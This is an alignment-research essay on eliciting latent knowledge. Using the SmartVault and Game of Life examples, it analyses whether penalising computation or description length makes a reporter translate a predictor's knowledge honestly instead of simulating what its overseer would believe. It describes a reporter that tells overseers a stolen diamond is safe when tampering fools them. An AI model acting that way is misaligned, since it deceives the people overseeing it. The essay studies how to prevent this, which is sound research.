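# The cost of simulating an overseer compared with the cost of translating a predictor's internal state

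## Two ways for a model to answer questions about what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including things people cannot check for themselves. Knowledge is latent when it affects the model's output but does not appear in it. For instance, a model that forecasts instrument readings may predict a run of zeros because it internally represents the instrument as frozen, but the forecast shows only the zeros. People who judge a plan by its forecast results can then approve a bad plan because the forecast omits a fact that would have changed their decision.

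Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping AI systems safe. They examined the obvious remedy, which is to train the model to answer questions and reward correct answers, and found that a model can do perfectly in such training in two ways. It can translate its internal picture of the world into human terms, or it can work out what the people grading it would say. Both ways give the same answers to every question the graders can judge correctly, but they can give opposite answers to the rest. One suggestion for getting the model to translate is to penalise computation, in the hope that translating takes less computation than working out what the graders would say.

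### The vault

The 2021 report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the building's many actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system uses a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, evaluate the forecast footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage looks best.

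A search over enough sequences of actions may well find one that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing picture on camera. That sequence would score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they do not want to rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and partly because it seems unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

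If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its calculation must take the tampering into account. So the designers attach a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

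The reporter needs training too, and its training answers come from an *overseer*, a person (possibly with AI assistance) who looks at the footage and the actions and says what happened. The overseer can label only the cases they understand, which in practice might be scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. The designers hope that a reporter that answers correctly on all of these easy scenes will also answer truthfully about harder ones.

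### Two pictures of the same room

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues specify how the predictor and the overseer each think. They suppose that both use a Bayes net, which is a way of writing down a probabilistic picture of the world. Each node in the net stands for something that can take different values, such as whether a thief is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a rule that gives the probability of its values once the nodes pointing to it are fixed. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

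$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

Running the net forwards is easy because it only requires drawing a value for each node in turn, starting at the top. Inference, which means reasoning back from an observation to its causes, is harder. For example, if the film shows a diamond, working out how likely it is that a thief has taken the real one requires weighing the possible explanations against each other, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

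In the test case, the predictor uses a net that training happened to produce. It fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, infers a probability distribution over all the others, and uses that distribution to predict the later footage. The overseer uses a different net, built from human concepts. It watches all the footage, fixes the nodes for the footage and the actions, infers the rest, and answers the question from the relevant nodes.

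A *direct translator* is a reporter that starts from what the predictor has already inferred. For each human concept in the question, it applies some function to the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the overseer has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which human description fits its location, and sets the overseer's node to that value. Then it reads off the answer.

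An *overseer simulator*, which the 2021 report calls the human simulator, takes much less from the predictor: the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage. It feeds these into a copy of the overseer's net, does the same inference as the overseer would, and reads off the answer. The simulator fills in the net with what the overseer *would* believe after watching the footage, whereas the translator fills it in with what the overseer *should* believe.

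Christiano and colleagues also give a version exact enough to program, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability distribution $P(w)$ over complete histories $w$ of the grid. The overseers see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell thing that moves diagonally. Ask how probable it is that a given object is at a given place and time, and the two reporters compute

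$$\text{translator}=\sum_w P(w)\,[\,w \text{ has the object's cell pattern there}\,]$$

$$\text{simulator}=\sum_w P(w)\sum_h P_H(h \mid \text{obs}(w))\,[\,h \text{ has the object there}\,]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise, $\text{obs}(w)$ is the series of cell counts that the overseers would see, and $P_H(h\mid\cdot)$ is the probability they would then give to a history $h$ told in terms of objects. The translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns. The simulator needs the overseers' whole theory of how objects behave.

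If a thief walks into the vault and carries off the diamond in full view of the camera, the predictor infers the theft and predicts footage of an empty pedestal. The translator reads from the predictor's internal state that the diamond is in the thief's bag, and answers that it is gone. The simulator gives the same answer by applying the overseer's reasoning to the predicted footage.

Another attack depends on a fact about transistors that the overseer doesn't know. Under conditions that look harmless, the camera's memory becomes corrupted, and the film keeps showing a diamond after the theft. The predictor has again inferred a theft, say with 99% probability, so the translator answers that the diamond is gone. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 100 before seeing the film, and thinks a stolen diamond would still appear on film only 1 time in 1,000. Film of a diamond on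 its pedestal then lowers the overseer's probability of theft to about 1 in 100,000, so the simulator answers with great confidence that the diamond is safe.

### Why the training score cannot tell them apart

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall from the overseer's labels. If every label is correct, the translator and the simulator both match all of them, the first by reporting the truth and the second by reporting the overseer's opinion. Their loss is the same, so the labels do not favor either one. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and that this is reason enough not to trust the method.

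Label errors break the tie in the simulator's favour. If a trick of the light fooled the overseer in three of a million labelled scenes, the simulator reproduces those mistakes and matches every label, while the translator answers truthfully and is penalised three times. This advantage depends on the mistakes being predictable, since a simulator cannot anticipate a random slip of the finger. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given what the model sees, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. It proves that if training contains learnable mistakes, every model that earns the maximum available reward is a simulator of the evaluator.

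The 2021 report nevertheless sets label errors aside, and it describes several ways to reduce them. The loss could penalise an answer only when the overseer is sure that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that the overseer abstains in doubtful cases. Designers could also find the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and check those again. The report suggests that, with care, an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable. It also suggests that some errors would be tolerable. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach an honest reporter, a training method that already favours honesty can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. It seems right to leave label errors until later, because even perfect labels would only leave an honest reporter tied with one that simulates the overseer.

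### What feedback on behaviour can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect feedback throughout training cannot settle the tie with certainty. They describe the model's environment as a causal diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for the model's decisions and its reward. They define an honest answer as the value to which the model itself assigns the highest probability. They also show that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers is not in itself a mistake, but problems arise outside the training data.

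Their example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training snippets correctly, and the model learns to match the labels. After training, the model is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Saying whether the code works and saying what the engineer would say required the same answer on every training snippet, but they now require different answers. A model that had learned to say what the engineer would say would also have had a flawless training record, so a training method that doesn't favor one flawless model over another may produce it.

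The theorem has several premises:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make them on at least one distribution outside.
- The model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them without ambiguity.
- The model is not mistaken about its own inputs.
- The training method is *indifferent* between models that perform optimally in training, in the sense that, for all the developers know, it may output any of them.

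(The companion theorem on learnable mistakes needs more. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the answer affects nothing in the environment except the reward and that the best policy changes when the environment's probabilities change.)

Assuming shared variables makes the problem easier than in the vault case, where predictor and overseer have different nets, so the tie does not depend on translation being difficult. The proof relies almost entirely on indifference, which deserves some suspicion because gradient descent, the usual training method, favours some models over others that score equally well. But developers do not know which models it favours here, and the definition concerns what they know. The theorem therefore leaves open how likely an honest model is. It does show that any guarantee must come from a preference between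 models whose answers in training are identical, and that this preference must be based on something other than the answers.

Researchers have therefore looked inside the reporter, at how complex it is, which parts of the predictor's state it reads, and how much computation it does. One way they have tried to make training more likely to produce the translator is a *speed penalty*, a term in the loss that grows with the reporter's computation. Christiano remains critical of behavioural training. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post on rejoining the Alignment Research Center as its director, he wrote that no arrangement of such training can penalise a model for merely seeking reward, and that the center is now looking for mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do.

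### What a solution has to achieve

Christiano and colleagues set two demanding conditions. The first is *competitiveness*. They compare any proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the predictor that someone would train without trying to make it honest. A solution may use only a little more computation in training than this benchmark, must run about as fast, and must predict about as well. If honesty requires much more computation or makes predictions much worse, somebody will be tempted to deploy a system without it.

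This condition rules out the most natural solution, which is to educate the overseer until they understand everything the predictor does. AI assistants might speed up ordinary science and pass on the results, but science may not find a given piece of knowledge as efficiently as gradient descent does. The report compares a hypothetical future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain step by step why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more compute to train. An overseer educated within the permitted budget may therefore still know less than the predictor, and a simulator of that overseer will still be wrong where the overseer lacks the predictor's knowledge.

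The second condition is that a solution should work in the worst case. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder may object that the situation is incoherent or argue that the strategy would find the good reporter after all. If neither objection holds, the proposal fails, however unlikely the situation. The Bayes-net test case is one such situation. The paper acknowledges that a real network is unlikely to be so tidy, but argues that such a predictor is possible and that it would be strange if a sound method worked on messy networks and failed on a neat one.

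The breaker must also meet three conditions. The question must be about something concrete, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must know the right answer. The paper doesn't define knowledge but gives signs of it. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and is the reason its predictions succeed. The transistor attack meets the conditions because the predictor predicts the film correctly only by taking account of the theft.

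They defend these strict rules by arguing that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also find simple extreme cases quick to think through. In *My research methodology*, an earlier post about the same approach, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. Under these rules, a counterexample shows that a proposal can fail, but is little guide to how often it would fail in networks that people actually train. A speed penalty fails as soon as the breaker can describe one coherent predictor and one overseer for which simulating the overseer takes less computation than translating the predictor's internal state and still gets a perfect score.

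## The argument from growing costs, and where the costs cross

A penalty on computation can favour the translator only if the translator scores lower than the simulator on whatever the penalty measures. The penalty could measure the length of the reporter's description, its total running time, or the computation it adds to what the predictor has already done. These measures can rank the same two reporters differently.

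### Three kinds of cost

The *description length* of a reporter is the amount of information it takes to write the reporter down. For a program, this is the number of bits of code. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent, so researchers use stand-ins such as the sum of the squared weights. The *running time* is the number of operations it takes to answer one question, including the predictor's operations. The *extra time* is the number of operations the reporter adds once the predictor has run. Translation cost and simulation cost are both measured as extra time.

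A program with a short description can take a long time to run. A two-line program can loop for a year, and in the Game of Life a few rules govern a grid of any size. Conversely, an enormous table of stored answers takes many bits to write down but very little time to consult.

The translator and the simulator are usually most fairly compared by the time they add to the predictor's, because the owner of the vault has to run the predictor anyway and both reporters use its results. Suppose the predictor does $10^{15}$ operations on an input, translation adds $10^{12}$ and simulation adds $10^{15}$. Simulation adds a thousand times as many operations as translation, but its total is only about twice as large ($2\times10^{15}$ compared with $1.001\times10^{15}$). If a penalty is proportional to computation, the difference between the two reporters' penalties is the same whether or not the predictor's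 operations are counted, because they add the same amount to both.

The predictor's computation stops cancelling if the reporter can read the predictor's state partway through. Christiano and colleagues describe a variant of the penalty that counts the reporter's own computation plus the computation the predictor used to produce the values the reporter reads. A translator could then stop as soon as the predictor has inferred that a thief takes the diamond. A simulator of someone who watches the whole film would need the predictor's computation up to the last frame, and all of it would count toward the penalty.

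The alignment researcher Abram Demski combined length and time in a single score, as part of an attempt to say when a predictor counts as knowing something. Consider programs that receive a full record of the predictor's computation and report some fact about the world. A program may decline to answer, but must be right whenever it does answer. If it has length $K$ and takes time $T$, its score is

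$$K+\log_2 T$$

and the predictor's knowledge of the fact is more accessible the lower the best available score. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores $6+3=9$. So does a program of length 7 that runs for 4 steps, because halving the time is worth one unit of length. One reason to take the logarithm is that there are about $2^K$ programs of length $K$, so trying each of them for $T$ steps takes about $2^K T$ steps. In the example that is $64\times 8=512$, or $2^9$. The score therefore measures roughly how hard it would be to find the program by brute force as well as to run it.

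### How a speed penalty breaks the tie

With a speed penalty, training reduces a sum instead of the loss alone:

$$\text{total}(r)=\text{loss}(r)+\lambda\,C(r)$$

Here $r$ is a reporter, $C(r)$ is the average number of operations it spends on a question, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the designers choose. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more error they will accept to save an operation. Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode in which several penalties have this form and differ only in the last term. That term is the time the reporter takes to answer in the speed penalty, and the sum of the squared parameters in the penalty on description length.

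The translator has the lower total when

$$\text{loss}_{\text{trans}}-\text{loss}_{\text{sim}}<\lambda\,(C_{\text{sim}}-C_{\text{trans}})$$

If every label is correct, the left side is zero, and the cheaper reporter has the lower total for any positive $\lambda$, however small.

The size of $\lambda$ matters when the losses differ. In the earlier example of three mislabelled scenes in a million, suppose each mistake adds one unit of loss. The translator's average loss is then $3\times10^{-6}$ higher than the simulator's. If translation takes $10^{12}$ operations and simulation $10^{15}$, the penalty on the simulator's extra operations exceeds the translator's extra loss for any $\lambda$ above about $3\times10^{-21}$.

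There is also an upper limit on $\lambda$. A reporter that always answers "the diamond is safe" needs almost no computation, and if it is wrong about one training scene in ten, it would beat the translator once $\lambda$ exceeded about $10^{-13}$. That leaves a wide range between the two limits, but the upper limit falls as translation takes more computation, so designers would have to lower $\lambda$ as the predictor grew. Subtler shortcuts, such as skipping a check that matters in only one scene in a million, would lower the limit further because they might lose hardly any accuracy.

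Designers could instead set a hard limit on the reporter's computation. With the same figures, any limit between $10^{12}$ and $10^{15}$ operations allows the translator and excludes the simulator.

Both methods depend on the design of the network. An ordinary feed-forward network performs the same operations whatever its weights are, so a speed penalty would add the same amount to every reporter's total and have no effect. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that the reporter's parameters control how long it spends on an input. They would also calculate the amount of computation from the architecture and the input instead of timing it, because gradient descent requires a differentiable quantity.

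### The argument in four premises

The intuition in favour of a speed penalty is that looking up an answer takes less work than repeating the overseer's inference. For this advantage to last as models grow, something like the following has to be true:

1. Translation cost grows with P, the computation the predictor does on one input.
2. Simulation cost grows with R, the computation the overseer puts into answering one question.
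3. As the predictor grows, designers can make R outgrow translation cost.
4. Training selects the cheaper reporter.

The argument is meant to show that a speed penalty would select the translator even for very large predictors. As worded, the premises don't quite establish this, because the computation needed for simulation could grow with R and still be far smaller than R. If a simulator needed only $\sqrt R$ operations, it could simulate an overseer who spent $10^{18}$ operations on a question using $10^9$. Translation that took $10^{15}$ operations would then need a million times as many as simulation, even though the overseer used a thousand times as many operations as translation. The argument needs the computation for simulation to grow about as fast as R, or at least to stay above the computation for translation as R rises.

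The problem arises because translation takes longer as the predictor grows. If a translator could answer by reading a fixed number of the predictor's nodes, regardless of the predictor's size, translation time would level off. Designers would then need only one overseer whose reasoning took longer to simulate than the translation took, and wouldn't have to increase R with every new predictor.

Suppose instead that the computation needed to simulate an overseer grows more slowly than R. More careful overseers would still produce better labels, but they would not be proportionately harder to imitate. A simulator might reach their conclusions by a quicker method, or the training questions might be so easy that further thought never changes the answer. The second possibility is the weakness that Christiano and colleagues emphasise, and it would defeat the penalty even if designers could use any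 amount of oversight.

If R were limited, however, the penalty could work well for small predictors and then stop working once translation cost more than the most expensive oversight available. Such a limit is plausible because training has to stay competitive, and every label an overseer produces with AI help adds to the cost of training.

Finally, even if translation takes less computation than simulation, training might not produce a translator. Gradient descent might settle on a simulator early and never reach the translator, or it might find some other reporter that takes less computation than either. Christiano and colleagues say that direct translation would have to be an efficient way to gain speed, with no other change to the simulator saving even more time. This requirement is much stronger than beating one particular simulator, and I think it is the easiest part of the argument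 to overlook.

### A fixed overseer

The simplest case leaves the overseer as they are while the predictor grows. Take some purely illustrative numbers, in which translation costs one operation for every thousand that the predictor performs, and simulation always costs $10^{15}$ operations. The costs are equal when

$$\frac{P}{1000}=10^{15},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=10^{18}$$

This value of P is the *crossover*.

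| Predictor's computation, P | Translation cost | Simulation cost | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ | Translator, by a factor of 1,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ | Translator, by a factor of 10 |
| $10^{18}$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{15}$ | Neither |
| $10^{19}$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^{15}$ | Simulator, by a factor of 10 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{15}$ | Simulator, by a factor of 1,000 |

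If training selects the reporter that needs less computation, the penalty works as intended below the crossover. A predictor with P at $10^{17}$ gets a translator, which would report even the theft that exploits the unfamiliar fact about transistors. With P at $10^{19}$, the same method produces a simulator, which would report that the diamond is safe after that theft. The simulator still answers the training questions perfectly, so the training loss does not reveal the change. Experience with smaller predictors would also be misleading, because the method worked on them. A hard limit on computation fails at the same point, since beyond the crossover any limit high enough to allow the translator also allows the simulator.

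Designers can delay the crossover. A translator that was ten times more efficient would move it from $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$, and an overseer whose reasoning took a hundred times more computation to simulate would instead move it to $10^{20}$. How fast translation cost grows with P matters more than either. If translation took $\sqrt P$ operations per question, it would reach $10^{15}$ operations only when P was $10^{30}$. But any translation cost that grows without limit will eventually exceed a constant simulation cost.

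Under the 2021 report's worst-case rules, a crossover at any point is a failure. Somebody building a particular system would care much more about where it falls, and Christiano and colleagues allow that this may differ between real networks and the simple test case. As a caricature, they describe a method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than $10^9$ parameters but might keep working up to $10^{12}$ on a messier real system, because most of that system's parameters would not belong to a single model in which it performs inference. They expect the messiness to change when the problem appears, but not to make it easier to solve.

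The choice of penalty also moves the crossover. A speed penalty charges for every operation, whereas Demski's score charges for the logarithm of their number. In the last row of the table, the simulator saves nearly $10^{18}$ operations per question, but this improves its score by only about 10 units. If its description were more than 10 bits longer than the translator's, the translator would still have the better score. Suppose the simulator's description is 40 bits longer, and neither description changes as the predictor grows. The two scores are then equal when

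$$\frac{P}{1000}=2^{40}\times10^{15}$$

which puts the crossover at about $10^{30}$ instead of $10^{18}$. The logarithm weakens the effect of better oversight in the same way, since making simulation a thousand times more expensive would add only 10 units to the simulator's score. A combined score therefore shifts most of the contest from time to description length, where the translator has troubles of its own.

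### The same crossover in description length

Christiano and colleagues' first objection to penalising computation is the fixed-overseer case. They imagine a predictor whose Bayes net has $10^{13}$ nodes. Answering almost any question might then mean looking at a great many nodes, and the total computation adds up even if each node takes very little work. They say this would be enough for a counterexample if the simulator's running time were constant.

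Christiano and colleagues had already raised the same objection to penalising description length. The translator's description can grow with the predictor, whereas the length of the simulator's depends only on the overseer. The penalty may therefore fail to favour honesty, even though a simulator has to contain the overseer's whole theory of the world and a translator needs only a dictionary. If a predictor represents a room as rigid bodies, a fairly short rule may be enough to count the people in it. The rule is likely to be longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again if it represents fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic, and that the growth could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches between human concepts and the predictor's could have the same effect.

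One response is to train a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. Suppose the simulator's description is $10^9$ bits long and a general translator covers 10,000 concepts. They are equally long when each concept takes $10^5$ bits to translate. A translator for one concept would reach that length only if that concept took $10^9$ bits, while a simulator would still need nearly all of the overseer's picture of the world to answer well. Even one trustworthy answer could be useful, since designers could then train a general reporter to agree with it. Still, if the translation of a single concept can become arbitrarily long, this response only postpones the point at which the translator becomes longer than the simulator.

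Christiano and colleagues offer a reply to their own objection as it applies to computation. The simulator they are worried about draws the best conclusions it can about what happened in the vault, so it doesn't stop after a fixed amount of work, and doing this well may take more and more computation. The predictor has already done a great deal of inference, and a translator can reuse the results, while the simulator starts again from the footage. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this advantage may grow as the AI does, in which case the translator could need less computation than the simulator at every size.

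Reuse cannot help in the same way with description length. The translator's description can be shorter than the simulator's by at most the simulator's entire length, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The time a translator saves can be as large as the overseer's whole inference, which can grow without any change in the overseer's concepts. If an overseer thinks a thousand times longer about the same film, with the same picture of the world, the simulator's description barely grows, but its running time may increase a thousandfold unless it has a quicker way to reach the same answers.

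## How the cost of translation grows with the predictor

A translator saves the work of repeating the predictor's inference, but it still has to find the relevant results in the predictor's internal state and turn them into an answer. How much work this takes depends on how the predictor stores what it has inferred.

### Concepts that take one look

Translation takes the least computation when the predictor has a node for exactly what the overseer wants to know. Reading the node and answering takes the same few operations whether the predictor has a thousand nodes or $10^{13}$. A less direct match may take hardly any more computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that determines whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which takes two readings and a comparison.

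If the predictor spends a hundred times as long on inference in the same net, P rises a hundredfold, but the translator still reads two nodes. Adding nodes that describe the weather outside would not increase the translator's computation either. The premise that translation takes more computation as P grows can therefore hold only for some ways of scaling up the predictor.

One of these is representing the world in finer detail. The translator described earlier searches every point in space for the diamond. In a vault ten metres on each side, it has to check $10^9$ points if they are a centimetre apart and $10^{12}$ if they are a millimetre apart. The predictor has to infer a value for each of those points too, so its own computation rises at least as steeply, and translation takes no larger share of P than before. But translation takes a thousand times as many operations, while simulating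 a fixed overseer takes the same number as before.

The translator can avoid even this growth if the diamond is round and a centimetre across. Checking points half a centimetre apart would be sure to hit the diamond, and would take only $8\times10^9$ checks however finely the predictor divided the space.

### Layers of abstraction

When more layers of abstraction separate the predictor's nodes from human concepts, the rule for counting the people in a room gets longer, but its running time need not grow in the same way. If the predictor represents atoms, the translator may have to group atoms into molecules, molecules into larger pieces, and pieces into people. Suppose that each grouping combines $k$ items into one and handles every item once. Starting from $n$ atoms, the work is then

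$$n+\frac{n}{k}+\frac{n}{k^2}+\dots<\frac{k}{k-1}\,n$$

With groups of a thousand, the total is about 0.1% more than $n$, so the translator spends nearly all its time on the lowest layer. Another layer between atoms and people would add a rule to the translator's description but almost nothing to its running time. A new layer beneath the atoms would multiply the running time by the number of parts in each atom.

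But as with the diamond, the translator may not have to read everything. People are large, so it could count them by checking what is at regularly spaced points in the room, and it would need no more points if the predictor represented fields instead of molecules. For large physical objects, layers of abstraction seem more likely to lengthen the translator's description than its running time.

Besides mismatches about physics, Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor whose concepts are more abstract than the overseer's. It might forecast events decades ahead from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what any individual person wants or believes. To answer a question about one person, a translator would have to infer what those principles imply for that person, rather than just read the answer from the predictor's internal state.

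They worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower abstraction. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognise some internal structures but not many others, and suggest that models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. A fact might then be spread over many nodes, so that it could not be read from any small group of them.

The extreme case is a parity code. Suppose a billion nodes are each on or off, and the diamond is safe if the number of nodes that are on is even. Changing any one node reverses the answer, so a translator that has only these nodes to work from must read all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) lists several proposals that would penalise a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor. With a parity code, this penalty would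 be much larger for the translator than for a simulator that reads only the actions and the footage.

These costs are hard to describe in general because nobody has a general definition of the translator. Christiano and colleagues think of translation as joining two correspondences, one between the predictor's net and reality and one between reality and the overseer's net. They admit they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or give a general reason to expect that they exist. They therefore argue from cases in which the right translation is obvious.

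### A worked case in the Game of Life

The most detailed case is the Game of Life example, where the overseers can count the living cells in 1,000-by-1,000 blocks. They have built a theory of objects from these counts. A type A object consists of four cells that stay still, type D of five cells that move diagonally, and type E of thirteen cells that move along a row or column. The theory also has two other specific types, and catch-all categories called Active and Stable for anything confusing.

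Objects that collide become Active, and the overseers know only the odds of what happens next. At each step, an Active region has a 5% chance of decaying to an A, a 2% chance of emitting a D and a 0.1% chance of emitting an E. The Game of Life is deterministic, so these odds stand in for details the overseers cannot see. Their theory still answers many questions. For instance, if a D is at position (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it to be at (5, 11) at step 34.

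Suppose the question is whether a D is at some place and time. For each cell history that the predictor has not eliminated, the translator compares the cells at that place and time with the five-cell pattern of a D. The simulator instead checks the overseers' object histories against the block counts.

Translation is trivial when there are only five cells to compare. But Christiano and colleagues also consider much larger patterns, where a single object, simple to the overseers, consists of a huge number of cells. Comparing all $n$ cells of a pattern takes time proportional to $n$. Christiano and colleagues assume that the overseers' observations get coarser as objects get larger, so the time needed to check an object history against the observations grows more slowly than $n$. If $n$ is large enough, translation takes longer than simulation.

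To see where the crossover falls, suppose that the overseers consider $H$ object histories and that checking each one takes $\sqrt n$ operations. For each cell history, the costs are

$$\text{translation}=n,\qquad \text{simulation}=H\sqrt n$$

which are equal when $n=H^2$. With a million object histories, the crossover is at $10^{12}$ cells. Translation is a hundred times cheaper than simulation at $10^8$ cells and a hundred times more expensive at $10^{16}$. The number of cell histories makes no difference, because both reporters go through all of them. A similar crossover occurs in description length, since the translator must store the entire pattern, while the overseers' theory of how the object behaves grows more slowly.

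The result depends on the assumption about coarser observations. If the blocks stayed at 1,000 by 1,000, a pattern of $n$ cells would cover about $n/10^6$ of them, and checking an object history would also take time proportional to $n$. At one operation per block, a simulator with a million object histories to check would take as long as the translator at every size, and one with more histories would take longer.

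The simulator must also get the block counts with almost no extra computation. Counting the live cells in an area takes about as long as comparing them with a pattern, so a simulator that did its own counting would lose its advantage. Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the observations takes little computation, on the grounds that people designed them for their own use. A better justification is that the predictor has already extracted them from every cell history, to discard the histories that conflict with what the overseers have seen.

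Their assumption about the translator is more doubtful, because a translator could compare a random sample of cells instead of the whole pattern. If every wrong arrangement differed from the pattern in at least 1% of its cells, 1,000 random checks would miss the difference at most about once in 23,000 times, however large the pattern was. Sampling fails when a single misplaced cell matters, and in the Game of Life one wrong cell can destroy a moving object. Under the worst-case rules, the breaker can choose such patterns. For other patterns, one particular translator takes time proportional to $n$, but another could take less.

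Even beyond the crossover, translation can be a tiny part of the total computation. On a grid of $10^{15}$ cells, the predictor makes $10^{18}$ updates to follow one history for 1,000 steps. Comparing a pattern of $10^{12}$ cells takes a millionth as many operations.

### Does the predictor's computation set a limit?

Demski was concerned that translation might have no such limit. If the correct translation can require any amount of computation, a training process that has to run candidate reporters to test them cannot find it in a reasonable time. Anyone who hopes to solve the problem therefore needs an argument that translation cannot require too much computation.

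Christiano replied that a translator's computation can grow without limit as predictors grow, but that he did not think it could be arbitrarily large *relative to the predictor*. It might always be 0.1% of the predictor's, for example. His reason was that a fact counts as known only if it helps the predictor to predict, so it must play a part in the computation that produces the forecast. As a claim about running time, his suggestion amounts to

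$$\text{translation cost}\le P_{\text{used}}+c$$

where $P_{\text{used}}$ is the part of the predictor's computation that makes use of the fact, and $c$ depends only on the overseer's picture of the world. At worst, the translator would repeat that part of the computation and then put the result into human terms. Christiano offered this as a hope and did not prove it.

The parity code shows why the suggestion is plausible. If the predictor relies on the diamond's safety to forecast the film, it must at some point compute whether the number of nodes is odd or even, and a translator could read the result there. If the predictor never computes this, it is like someone who owns an encrypted book and can't read it. Demski used that example to argue that information nobody can feasibly use should not count as knowledge.

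A limit proportional to P would not prevent a crossover. In the earlier table, translation took 0.1% of P, and simulating a fixed overseer took less computation than translation once P passed $10^{18}$. The limit would still give designers a target, because a translator that met it would take less computation than simulation whenever simulation took more than $P+c$.

A later commenter objected that Christiano's limit covers only information that the predictor represents explicitly. A predictor may represent the diamond's location and the boundaries of the vault without having compared them. To say whether the diamond is inside, the reporter must do a further calculation, and other questions could require much longer ones. If a slip of paper in the vault has a 600-digit number on it, the predictor may represent every digit, but finding the number's prime factors could take longer than all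 the predictor's other computation.

The same critic suggested a way to limit the cost of any one question, which is to break it down into simpler questions until the predictor's internal state answers each of them directly:

$$\text{cost of question}\le\sum_s t_s$$

Here $t_s$ is the time step $s$ takes once the answers it depends on are available. If the vault is a rectangular box, the translator can compare each of the diamond's three coordinates with two walls, for six comparisons in total. Any finite list of questions has a limit of this kind, but no single limit covers all possible questions, because someone can always think of a question that takes more calculation.

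The objection holds for questions in general, but it matters little in the cases Christiano and colleagues care about. They require a reporter to reveal what the predictor knows, and a predictor that has never factorised the number doesn't know its factors. The vault's owner wants to know where the diamond is, and answering that takes a few more operations than reading the diamond's position.

Under Christiano's idea of knowledge, a predictor might count as not knowing that a thief took the diamond, even if it had inferred the theft. This could happen if the thief put a screen in front of the camera, because what happens behind the screen may have no effect on the film. The predictor could still have good reason to track hidden objects, since in some scenes the screen later rips. The inference would have used part of P, so an upper limit on the computation it took seems likely to hold. But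 a translator could no longer find the theft by tracing which parts of the predictor's computation affect that forecast.

### What it costs to read current models

Some methods of reading a neural network take very little computation. Language models store their intermediate results as *activations*, lists of numbers that each layer of the network updates for every token (a word or part of a word). A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. A high total indicates that a particular concept is present.

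In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a layer whose activations contain $d$ numbers does roughly $12d^2$ multiplications per token. A model with $d=10^4$ and 100 layers therefore does about $1.2\times10^{11}$ multiplications per token. A probe for one concept takes $10^4$, or about one for every 12 million that the model does.

Researchers can read many concepts at once with somewhat more work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another set. The original lens averages Jacobians from many positions in the text. The improved version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and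 combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to drop clusters that give poor readings. They found that the improved version shows the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably.

The finished lens is still a single linear map at each layer, from $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers. In the example above, applying one such map takes $10^8$ multiplications, about one for every 1,200 that the model performs. Turning the result into a ranked list of words takes further computation.

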